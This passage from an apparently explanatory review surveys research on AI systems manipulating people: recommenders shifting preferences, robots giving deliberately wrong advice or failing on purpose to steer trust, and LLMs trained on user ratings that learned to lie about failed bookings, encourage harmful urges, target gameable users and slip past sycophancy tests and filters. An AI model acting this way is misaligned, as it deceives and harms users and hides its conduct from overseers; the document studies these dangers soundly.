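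With Bob, Derek and Diana, however, at least one self objects to any influence, so ParetoUD permits no action. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all, which is reasonable advice for Bob's feed. But the rule lets every self the person could become veto an action, even a self that only a bad influence would produce, so it would also block some help that most people would welcome.

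All these examples use invented payoffs and only a handful of states. They prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would.

### What a shorter horizon removes and what it adds

Bob is safe if the system considers only one or two steps, so developers might shorten the horizon. This helps because an agent trained on short runs can't learn influence that takes longer than a run, since it never gets to carry it out. The agent also has less time to make up any reward it loses by exerting influence that does fit within a run.

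But an agent with a short horizon can also miss later harms. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed. An agent will always choose it if only the next click counts, but may learn to avoid it if a month of clicks counts. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon, though, might make it worthwhile for the agent to get the user addicted, which takes time.

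One constructed example shows that neither lengthening nor shortening a run is always safer. The agent commits at the start either to influencing the person or to leaving them alone. Leaving them alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 on each of the first two steps, earns 9 on the third, and earns one less on each step after that. The agent cannot change the person in a one-step run.

| Steps (H) | Influence | Leave alone | Better policy |
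|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

The agent gains by influencing the person's preferences at any horizon from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to do this.

It can also be hard to tell how short a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The site chooses one video at a time, but the length of the session depends on what it recommends next, so the prediction already takes later recommendations into account. If the site keeps retraining its predictions on the results, and they are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the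 effective horizon may be the longest one in the metrics the system optimises. On this view, a chat assistant that developers tune for next-month retention has a horizon of a month, even if it produces one reply at a time.

### Lock-in without an incentive

In Bob's case, an optimiser keeps him a believer because that raises its score. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show how lock-in could arise even if the assistant gains nothing from it. Their simulations pair each of 1,000 users with a personal assistant and track three quantities, each a list of 60 numbers:

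- V, the values the user holds
- M, the assistant's model of those values, which it builds from the user's past behaviour
- E, the values that would currently serve the user best, given social conditions

E drifts over time. Users learn from experience and move towards E, but they also move towards their neighbours, drift at random and feel a pull from the assistant. For one user without neighbours or random drift, each step changes V and M by

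- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the user learns from the world, λ is how fast the assistant updates its model, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that model. The paper calls α "alignment strength" but acknowledges that it is really a kind of influence. Because M is built from the past, the assistant always pulls the user towards an earlier version of themselves.

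If E moves at a constant speed, the user ends up following it at a fixed delay. Measured in steps, the delay is

1/w + α/(λw)

The first term is the user's own slowness, and the second is the assistant's drag. With the paper's default learning speed of w = 0.05, the formula gives these delays:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | User's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 steps |
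| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

A stronger pull increases the delay, and faster updating reduces it. Users in the simulations also did worse as the pull increased, and they took longest to recover from sudden changes when the pull was strong and updating was slow.

The user may not notice the problem. In the model, how likely someone is to use the assistant depends on how closely M matches V, and M trails V by 1/λ steps however strong the pull is. With λ = 0.1, the assistant is 10 steps behind the user whether the user is 40 or 120 steps behind the world. It seems to understand the user equally well in both cases, so they use it just as much. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the user trusts the assistant because the two agree, even as both fall behind the world. Sycophancy could make the trap worse by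 hiding whatever mismatch remains.

In a simulation of the trap, E underwent a sudden large change. Users whose assistant pulled weakly (α = 0.1) soon recovered. Those whose assistant pulled strongly (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps after the change, and they kept using the assistant heavily.

In the equations for a single pair, the user converges to the new E as long as the assistant keeps updating and E doesn't change again, so "trap" overstates this result. Once recovery is under way, the remaining distance halves about every 32 steps with the weaker pull and every 89 with the stronger one, compared with 14 for a user with no assistant. The user is locked in permanently only if the profile never updates. In that case, they stop after covering a share w/(w + α) of the distance, which is a third with the weaker pull and an eleventh with the stronger.

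The model also leaves out half of the trust trap. High trust leads to heavy use, but use doesn't affect influence, so the assistant has just as much influence on someone who has stopped using it. The equations explain why a user might get no warning, but they can't be used to test the full loop from trust to use to influence and back to trust.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for a single pair under steady drift, any increase in the assistant's pull makes the outcome worse. But this follows almost directly from their assumptions that the assistant can only pull users towards their past, never help them learn, and that E is the right place to be. They concede that society may move in a harmful direction, in which case an anchor to older values could protect people. For example, if Alice's friends all took up online gambling, she might be glad of an assistant that remembered she used to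 disapprove of it.

An extension of the model lets users' values shape social conditions in return. If those conditions respond to users as fast as users learn from them, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without assistants. The default assistant reduces this fraction to a third, and one with α = 0.5 reduces it to a seventh. Users then have less catching up to do, but only because society has slowed down too. These numbers depend on settings that nobody has measured in real people.

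### From reward to influence, premise by premise

Lock-in through an outdated profile needs no reward. The claim that training will push an agent to change people does depend on reward, and it needs four premises:

1. The agent's actions can change the person's cognitive state.
2. The change raises the agent's total reward.
3. Training can find a policy that produces the change.
4. Nothing blocks that policy.

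The first premise is easy to accept in general, but it needs checking for each product and each kind of change. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is Bob's story in reverse, and most people would call it an improvement. But the experiment concerned beliefs, and its conversations were designed to change them, so it doesn't show that an ordinary recipe assistant changes what Alice wants from food. The field evidence on recommenders is mixed.

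The second premise requires that changing a person's preferences earn the agent more reward than the best it could do without changing them. If the assistant can delight Alice with healthy recipes, it has less to gain from lowering her standards. The incentive is strongest when honest help can do little more for the person, for example when the assistant can't solve someone's problem but can persuade them to stop minding it. Some changes also lower the reward, as when clickbait drives readers away. Whether the premise holds depends on the person, the scoring rule and the time horizon.

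The third premise concerns the difference between an optimal policy and the one a real system learns. Carroll and colleagues assume that people's reward functions, and how they change, are known. A real agent has to learn these from noisy feedback, and training can strengthen a way of influencing people only after the agent has happened to try it. Training can easily find flattery, which fits in a single reply, but a strategy that takes 20 conversations is much harder to find unless retraining on long-term metrics connects its early steps to the eventual gain. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Experiments that train language models on user ratings test this premise more directly.

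An agent may also learn to influence people other than its users. When paid raters judge conversations between a model and a user, the model's direct incentive is to influence the raters. A model that learned to impress raters might treat users the same way, but that is a further assumption, and it could be wrong if users respond to different things.

Developers have more direct control over the fourth premise than over the others. They can add other terms to the reward, such as accuracy, or penalise influence itself. In Bob's case, each exposure after the first earns 90 more than doing nothing. A penalty of 50 per exposure would therefore protect him only at horizons of up to five steps, and protecting him at every horizon would take a penalty of at least 90. To apply any such penalty, developers would have to recognise influence when it happened, which means knowing what Bob would have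 been like without the system. They would also have to be willing to apply it, even though Bob is a more enthusiastic customer once he has been influenced.

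## When an agent gains by steering trust

Bob's feed scored higher by changing what he wanted to see. An agent can also gain by changing how much a person trusts it, even if the person's goals stay fixed. People usually follow the recommendations of an adviser they trust, so if an agent's score depends on what people do, their trust affects its score. Robotics researchers have built explicit models of this, mostly for robots that advise a person who makes the final decision. The researchers want to improve how humans and robots work together, but in one simulation the robot's best strategy was to give bad advice on purpose.

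### Trust as a number

An agent needs two models to account for trust in its planning. A *trust dynamics model* predicts how trust changes after each success or failure. A *trust-behaviour model* predicts what the person will do at a given level of trust. With both, the agent can calculate how its next action will affect trust and how much it will gain or lose later as a result.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a dynamics model with two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. Expected trust is

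α / (α + β)

A correct recommendation adds 10 to α, and a wrong one adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. (One sentence in the paper swaps the meanings of α and β, but only this reading fits the formula.) Each outcome also changes trust less as experience accumulates. When α and β are both 100, a success raises trust by 2.4 percentage points, but when both are 1,000, it raises trust by only 0.25 points.

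*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which introduced the model, found that it accurately predicted most participants' trust. But some participants' trust fluctuated too much to predict, and others distrusted the robot regardless of how it performed.

### Why losing trust can pay

Guo and colleagues compare two trust-behaviour models. In both, the probability that someone follows a robot's recommendation equals their trust in the robot. When people don't follow it, the *disuse* model assumes they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, while the *reverse psychology* model assumes they do the opposite of what it recommends.

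Suppose people behave in this contrary way, there are two possible actions, and trust starts at exactly one half. The person is equally likely to follow the robot or defy it, so its advice makes no difference to what they do now. It only affects their trust next time:

| | α | β | Trust | Advice that works best next time | Chance that the person takes the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
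| **Now** | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | Either | 50% |
| **After a success** | 110 | 100 | 0.524 | Recommend the better action | 52.4% |
| **After a failure** | 100 | 120 | 0.455 | Recommend the worse action | 54.5% |

A failure gives the robot 4.5 percentage points of influence above chance, and a success gives it 2.4. A robot that plans ahead therefore does better by being wrong on purpose. This starts a self-reinforcing loop:

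1. Trust is below one half, so people defy the robot more often than they follow it.
2. The robot recommends the worse action, because they will probably do the opposite.
3. They then find out that the recommendation was wrong, and their trust falls.
4. They defy the robot more reliably, so recommending the worse action works even better.

When trust is above one half, the loop runs in the other direction. Good advice builds trust, which makes good advice more effective. The initial level of trust determines which loop wins out, but the tipping point is slightly above one half, so a robot that starts with trust just over one half will still try to lose it.

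Distrust is so useful in the long run because of the paper's simulation settings. The probability of a threat at each place the team visits is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so even a robot that knows this probability exactly can correctly predict whether there is a threat only about 75% of the time. If it always gives its best advice, α grows by 7.5 per visit on average and β by 5, so trust approaches 0.6 and people take the better action 60% of the time. Always giving the opposite advice instead brings trust toward 0.14, and people then take the better action 86% of the time.

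This gap exists because failures count twice as much as successes. If both counted equally, both strategies would lead people to the better action 75% of the time. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the ratio at about 1.5. At that ratio, the figures would be 67% and 82%, so distrust would still be more useful to the robot, as long as people really are contrary.

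### The reconnaissance mission

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated mission in which a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans for threats and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. The team then receives a penalty that combines injury and lost time. If there is a threat, the penalty is 61 with gear and 110 without. If the site is empty, it is 50 with gear and 6 without. The robot and the person share this penalty, so the robot gains nothing by harming its partner.

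The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Each cell gives the team's score, with final trust in brackets. Based on the penalties, a person who always followed this robot would score about −680, and one who tossed a coin at each site would score about −850.

| The robot's model of a distrustful person | What the simulated person does | Robot rewarded for the task only | Robot also rewarded for gaining trust |
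|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Does the opposite | Ignores the robot | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Ignores the robot | Ignores the robot | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |
| Ignores the robot | Does the opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |

In the top row, the robot's model is correct and people are contrary. Rewarded for the task alone, the robot lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.22 and scores −768, which is better than the −798 it scores with people whose trust starts at 0.67. The manipulation therefore works as measured by task score. Guo and colleagues warn that it could eventually lead people to stop using the robot, but the simulated person has no option to stop.

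To discourage the manipulation, the researchers added a bonus for gaining trust, worth about 30 at the first site and less than 1 by the tenth. Final trust rises to 0.35, but the score falls to −833, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Raising a contrary person's trust from 0.33 first moves it towards 0.5, where the robot has no influence over them, and 15 sites are too few to get well past that point. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus barely lowers the score (−801 instead of −798). Because the bonus fades, it also doesn't completely remove the incentive to manipulate. At the last site, the robot still gives contrary advice to people who distrust it.

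The robot does badly when its model of the person is wrong. If it expects people to defy it but they only ignore it, it gives bad advice for no benefit, and the team scores −809 instead of a possible −711. If it expects people to ignore it but they defy it, its honest advice backfires and the team scores −878, worse than a coin toss. A designer who had to choose one model for a robot rewarded only for the task would do better on average by assuming that people ignore it, unless they thought the chance of defiance was above about 47%.

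The trust bonus also protects against one of these mistakes. It raises the score by 46 points if the robot wrongly assumes that people are contrary, but lowers it by 65 if they really are. All these differences are reliable over 10,000 missions, but scores typically vary by about 140 points from one mission to the next, so a team in the field might never notice that its robot was misleading it.

### If distrustful people ignore the robot

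The robot stops manipulating people if it assumes that those who distrust it use their own judgement. Bad advice then no longer pushes anyone towards the better action. It misleads those who still follow it and makes the others less likely to listen next time. Because the robot has better information than the person, the team does best when the person listens, and the robot earns that trust by giving correct advice.

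This depends on the robot treating its own information as more accurate than the person's. When Guo and colleagues reversed that assumption, the robot scored higher if people distrusted it, because they would rely on their own better judgement. Losing trust might even be appropriate in that case, though giving wrong advice would be a questionable way to lose it.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, adopted a version of the disuse model for this reason. They argue that it removes the manipulation without any trust bonus, as long as the robot and the person have the same values. But if the person cares more about avoiding injury and the robot gives more weight to saving time, the robot could gain by steering the person away from what they want, even if they ignore the robot whenever they distrust it.

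They tested this kind of mismatch with 12 engineering students, who each completed three missions of 40 sites. One robot learned how each student weighed health against time and based its advice on those weights. A second learned the student's weights but based its advice on its own, and a third assumed that the student's weights matched its own. Students trusted the first robot most and agreed with it most often. The result is preliminary because there were so few participants, but it suggests that a robot can gain a person's trust by pursuing that person's goals, without planning to manipulate them.

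### Building trust and breaking it on purpose

Before the work on reverse psychology, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot planner that accounts for a person's trust and tested it with people, as described in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their model, the *trust-POMDP*, is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning the robot can't see part of the current state. The hidden part is the person's trust, which the robot has to infer from what the person does.

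A robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, a person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The reward for a successful pick-up is 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. There is no penalty for dropping a bottle, but the penalty is 4 for dropping the can and 9 for breaking the glass. The researchers fitted models of trust and behaviour to data from 222 people online. Including trust only slightly improved the models' predictions of when people would step in.

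They then compared two robots, neither of which ever dropped anything. One ignored trust and reached for the glass first. The other, trust-aware robot began with the bottles, which people let it take even if they didn't trust it much, and left the glass until last. When the trust-aware robot reached for the glass, participants stepped in 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 people and 71% less often in an experiment with a real robot and 20 people. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

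This is a relatively harmless way to steer trust, because the robot really could handle the glass. But the model treats trust as a single number covering every object, so success with the bottles would make people more willing to let the robot take the glass even if it were bad with glasses. A robot penalized for breakages would have little reason to exploit this, but one rewarded for how often people let it continue would have a reason to.

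Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that breaks the glass 90% of the time. They also let it fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot begins by reaching for the can, partly to test the person's trust. If the person doesn't step in, it infers that they trust it too much, deliberately fails with all three bottles and only then reaches for the glass. By then the person is likely to take the glass themselves.

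The robot loses 0.9 in total by failing deliberately. Being allowed to try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, while an intervention is worth 0. The robot therefore comes out ahead if the failures make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. The person's trust ends up closer to what the robot deserves with glasses, but they have learned something false about how well it handles bottles. The researchers chose this method partly because their robot arm couldn't talk. A chat assistant in the same position could say that it is unreliable at the task.

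The simulation also included a robot that maximised trust instead of the team's score. It did worse, averaging −1.65 over 10,000 runs, compared with −1.36 for the robot that sometimes lowered trust. This result comes from simulated people whose behaviour the researchers modelled on real participants, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a finding from a human-subject study. The experiments with people didn't include a trust-maximising robot or any failures.

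### What an agent would do for trust

In the reconnaissance mission, the robot gets the trust bonus only for correct recommendations. The person always finds out whether there was a threat, so the robot can't get the bonus by sounding confident or hiding its mistakes. It is called a trust bonus only because trust in this model comes from accuracy.

An agent rewarded for gaining trust, no matter how, could take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' trust-maximising robot reaches for the fragile glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so people are most likely to take the glass away and never see the robot break it. If they do let it try, an early failure reduces trust less than a later one would. The robot gains trust by avoiding situations in which people would learn how bad it is at handling glasses.

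Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found a more troubling shortcut in a simulation of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are. The robot knows whether the claim is true and advises its partner whether to challenge it. When trust is low, the simulated partner tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises, so the robot can use bad advice to get the right result. The partner learns whether the advice was good only after a challenge, when the cards are turned over.

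Yu and colleagues trained robots with different rewards on 8,000 simulated games, and then counted how often each successfully used contrary advice on a distrustful partner:

| What the robot is rewarded for | Deception the partner could discover | Deception that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Team result | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team result and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, and trust only while it is low | 192 | 1,468 |

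Compared with the first robot, the third cut the deception that could reduce people's trust in it by 94%, but used more than three times as much deception that people wouldn't detect. Yu and colleagues regard this as a better balance between trust and performance. The result also shows that rewarding trust can teach an agent to deceive people only where they won't find out. Total deception fell by more than half, but the third robot also gave distrustful partners worse help. They made the right decision 42% of the time, compared with 53% when the advice was random.

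Trust can also be high when a robot performs badly. Kalluri simulated teams in several scenarios, and trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, although the team completed only a third of its tasks. Because this result comes from a model, it doesn't show that trust and performance often diverge in real teams. The simulation matched the published evidence on only four of the eight influences on trust that Kalluri checked.

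Another possible shortcut is to lose trust in order to win it back. If a bonus pays for every increase in trust but charges nothing for a decrease, an agent could collect it repeatedly by alternating between failures and recoveries. (It might, for instance, make small mistakes so that it can apologise for them.) Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, use a form of reward that avoids this. Let Φ be a score for the current state of trust. At each step the robot receives the new score minus the old one, so over a whole mission, leaving aside the discount on later rewards, it receives

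(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … + (Φₙ₊₁ − Φₙ) = Φₙ₊₁ − Φ₁

The terms in between cancel out, so an agent that returns to where it started earns nothing extra. The researchers also prove that a suitable Φ keeps the loss in task performance below a limit that the designer sets. In their version of the reconnaissance mission, a higher limit made the robot give honest advice over a wider range of trust levels.

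They found that with a large trust reward, the robot's expected total was highest when trust started low, and they think this may be because there was more trust left to gain. The sum above subtracts the starting score, so a low start raises the total whatever the robot does. This doesn't give the robot an incentive to seek distrust, because it would immediately lose reward if it lowered trust halfway through.

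The agent can still earn this kind of reward by any method that raises the final score. In the 2023 simulation, Φ depends only on the number of correct recommendations, so the robot again has to be right. The researchers suggest that a designer could also reward the robot for moving trust towards a target, rather than always raising it, so that trust matches what the robot deserves. The designer would then have to know the right target, and the agent might still reach it by deception, as the robot with the bottles did.

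### Planning against people

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant used a model of trust to harm real people's performance. Seventy-five university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game in teams of three. Each team had an AI assistant, and after discussing each question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

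For ten rounds the assistant behaved normally and was right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it chose when to mislead the team by weighing the immediate damage against the trust it would lose. With some teams, the assistant planned using an extended version of the α and β model, and with others it used a neural network trained on earlier players' choices.

The neural network predicted people better than the simpler model and did more harm. Teams that faced it scored significantly lower than they had in the first ten rounds and did significantly worse than teams that faced the simpler model. The simpler model's effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Players gave the assistant's answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but much of the damage happened before they stopped trusting it.

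The comparison has weaknesses. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a change in the questions could explain part of the fall in scores. No team played with an assistant that lied without planning around trust either, so the study can't show how much the planning added, though the difference between the two models suggests that it added something. Players also learned the right answer after every round, which rarely happens outside games. Musaffar and colleagues point out that the attack relies on this feedback to track trust, so it may not work where results are slow or ambiguous. But slow feedback would also give people less chance to notice that an assistant was misleading them.

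The researchers rewarded this assistant for hurting the team, while Guo and colleagues' robot in the reconnaissance mission shared its partner's goals and still learned to mislead. The trivia experiment shows that planning around trust can work against people, but it doesn't show that an agent with ordinary goals would choose to do it. The assistant also didn't rely on contrary behaviour, since it needed the players to follow its wrong answers.

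### Do people do the opposite?

The reverse-psychology loop depends on distrustful people defying advice rather than ignoring it. The 2021 paper supports this with research on how people deal with each other, not with machines. Simulations by Guo, Yang and Shi and by Yu and colleagues have since reproduced the manipulation, but they build contrary behaviour into the simulated person, so they can't show whether real people behave this way.

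Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, tested a robot that planned as if distrustful people would do the opposite of what it recommended. Its reward included a trust bonus, and it advised 45 participants at 100 sites each. The researchers reported that its predictions of trust were typically off by about 13 points out of 100, but not whether distrustful participants actually behaved this way. They concluded that future studies should consider other models of behaviour.

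There is some evidence that people who distrust a system stop using it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants received help in judging whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. When the two didn't match, participants used the AI's help less often, and those who trusted its predictions less also used its help less. The correlation was modest (0.345), and it doesn't rule out that a few participants were being contrary.

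With only two options, a single decision can't show whether someone ignored the robot's advice to put on gear or defied it, because they may leave the gear off in either case. A test would have to compare people's choices with what they do without advice. Suppose people put on gear at 60% of similar sites without advice, and their trust in the robot is 0.2. If the robot recommends gear, they would wear it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the time under the disuse model and 20% under the reverse psychology model. A small experiment could detect a gap that large, especially among the people who distrust a robot throughout.

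Outside these two-option tasks, an agent would also gain much less from people doing the opposite of what it advises. If the robot advises against gear, the person can only do the opposite by putting it on. But if Alice distrusts her assistant and it recommends pizza, she could do the opposite by eating almost anything else, so bad advice wouldn't reliably lead her to the salad.

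## What agents learn from users' approval

The robots that steered people's trust planned ahead using a model of how trust works. A chat assistant has no such model built in, and its developers often learn from users only whether they liked a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) that training on this signal can still teach an assistant to mislead people. Their experiments test whether training produces the kind of influence that is rewarded in the formal models.

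### From ratings to behaviour

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. **Collect.** The current model talks to users. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment.
2. **Rate.** Each user scores the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. **Select.** The training program keeps the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and discards the rest.
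4. **Update.** An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusts the weights to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. The updated model then collects the next batch.

KTO suits user feedback because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual replies. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which users rarely do. In these experiments, a second language model played the users and predicted how each would rate a reply.

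Selection can quickly make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that 8 of 160 replies leave out a health warning, and that users rate those 8 highest. They make up 5% of all replies but 8 of the 10 selected as good examples. After the update, more replies leave out the warning, and a few may also encourage the risky behaviour. If users rate those even higher, the next update reinforces them.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, since it could find harmful replies only through random variation in its output. They saw the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler algorithm that learned only from the best conversations gave similar results more slowly, which suggests that the cause is the feedback rather than KTO.

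### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations, so that the model never trained on the same one twice. They covered four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned to do | Average rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage the urge | 4.3 → 8.6 |
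| **Booking** | Not hearing about errors | Claim that a failed booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| **Advice on actions** | Replies after a risky choice that felt good | Play down the risks so that the user takes them | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| **Politics** | Agreement with their ideology | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.8 → 9.6 |

In therapy talk, users describe one of 12 problems, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and hint at what they would like to hear. One user is a chef who has stopped using heroin but is tempted to take it again before a critic's visit. The trained model tells him that taking it is a great idea.

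In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. According to its instructions, any ticket details it gives after an error will be wrong. After training, it told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table. The couple rate the reply before they get to the restaurant, so the lie gets a good rating.

The advice setting comes closest to the full loop between agent and person, because the model's reply changes what the user does, and the user's experience then affects later ratings. In one example, a transplant patient who is undecided, like the other users in this setting, asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained model suggests trusting their gut, and the simulated patient skips the dose, feels liberated and happily continues the conversation. Here the model gets approval by changing what someone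 decides, whereas in therapy talk it mostly endorses what they already wanted.

In the politics setting, the model guesses the user's views from their wording. It agreed with users fairly often even before training. After training, when a user suggested that political change sometimes requires violence, it agreed and praised Stalin's methods.

Some of these habits carried over to other settings. A model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings, and booking users rated it 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. But training on bookings didn't make the model better at pleasing therapy users, who rated it 3.9, compared with 4.3 for the original.

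All the main experiments used conversations of one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful. The results therefore show that a model easily learns quick ways to win approval during training, but not whether it would learn ways that take longer.

### Singling out susceptible users

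Many people who confide in a therapy chatbot would rather hear a difficult truth than have it encourage a harmful urge, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Those they call *gameable* rated such encouragement highly, while the others rated it badly. Each conversation began with a memory profile that described gameable users as easily led or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

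Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly. In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Mateo asks for help because he keeps shouting at his staff and his wife. The model offers to explore what causes his anger if he is described in his profile as open to feedback, but tells him to shout more if he is described as thinking the chatbot is infallible.

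The ratings show why training favours this. The last column of the table below gives the average rating each model would get if 2% of its users were gameable.

| Model | Gameable users | Other users | Average with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| **Trained on gameable users only** | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| **Trained on the 2% mixture** | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

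A model that encouraged everyone would get terrible ratings, so encouragement raises the average rating only if the model can tell which users are gameable. Even then, the gain is tiny. If the model in the last row had received the same ratings from the majority but its rating from gameable users had stayed at 4.30, its average would have been 7.08 instead of 7.13. A developer watching the average would hardly notice a difference of 0.05, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with gameable users.

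The model also needs strong clues that a user is gameable. Judging by the first two rows, encouragement raises the rating by 4.3 points if the user is gameable and lowers it by 5.4 if not, so it increases the expected rating only when the user is at least 55% likely to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 60 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the probability that high. A profile that describes someone as gullible can easily be a strong enough clue, but one ambiguous sentence probably can't.

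A model can also identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and in one version the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The model learned to target users by colour faster than by gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In other versions there was no profile, and the opening messages were either hard to tell apart or identical, so the model had to rely largely on the user's second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of those with the others, mistakenly giving them encouragement they didn't want.

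Standard tests missed the targeting. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, one measuring how far a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions and the other how far it changes the model's feedback on a piece of work. A third test measured how often the model completes sentences with toxic text. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic text |
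|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| **Therapy talk, all users gameable** | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| **Therapy talk, 2% gameable** | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Therapy talk, all gameable, safety data added** | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. The test questions don't include a profile of a susceptible person, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour.

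*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a single user's votes can durably change what a model trained on feedback tells other users.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed publicly available safety datasets, which contain examples of good behaviour, into each round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy talk barely fell, even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data. But the model's test scores improved, as the last row of the table shows. A developer who relied on those tests would have picked this model as the safest of the four. A likely explanation is that the safety data resembles the test questions more than it resembles conversations with gameable users.

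They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a detailed list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model learned from borderline ones that got through. Users' ratings still determined which of the remaining replies counted as good examples. In one conversation, a truck driver wonders whether he needs smoking to do his job, and the model tells him he does.

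In booking and advice, the filter often missed subtler influence. For bookings, it had access to the hidden errors and was told that concealing them was deceptive. This stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When one user worried that subtitles might spoil a film festival, it agreed that they can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. This reply contains no false statement, and the user never finds out that the booking system was down. The new behaviour was harder to notice, because users would eventually discover that a booking had not been made but might never realise they had been discouraged. Similarly, in the simulated card game, rewarding robots for trust moved their deception to places where it stayed hidden.

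### Reasoning that justifies the reward

Developers might hope to catch such behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues gave a private scratchpad to a model trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. The model could use the scratchpad to plan each reply, and they asked it to keep questioning its motives until it reached the root of them.

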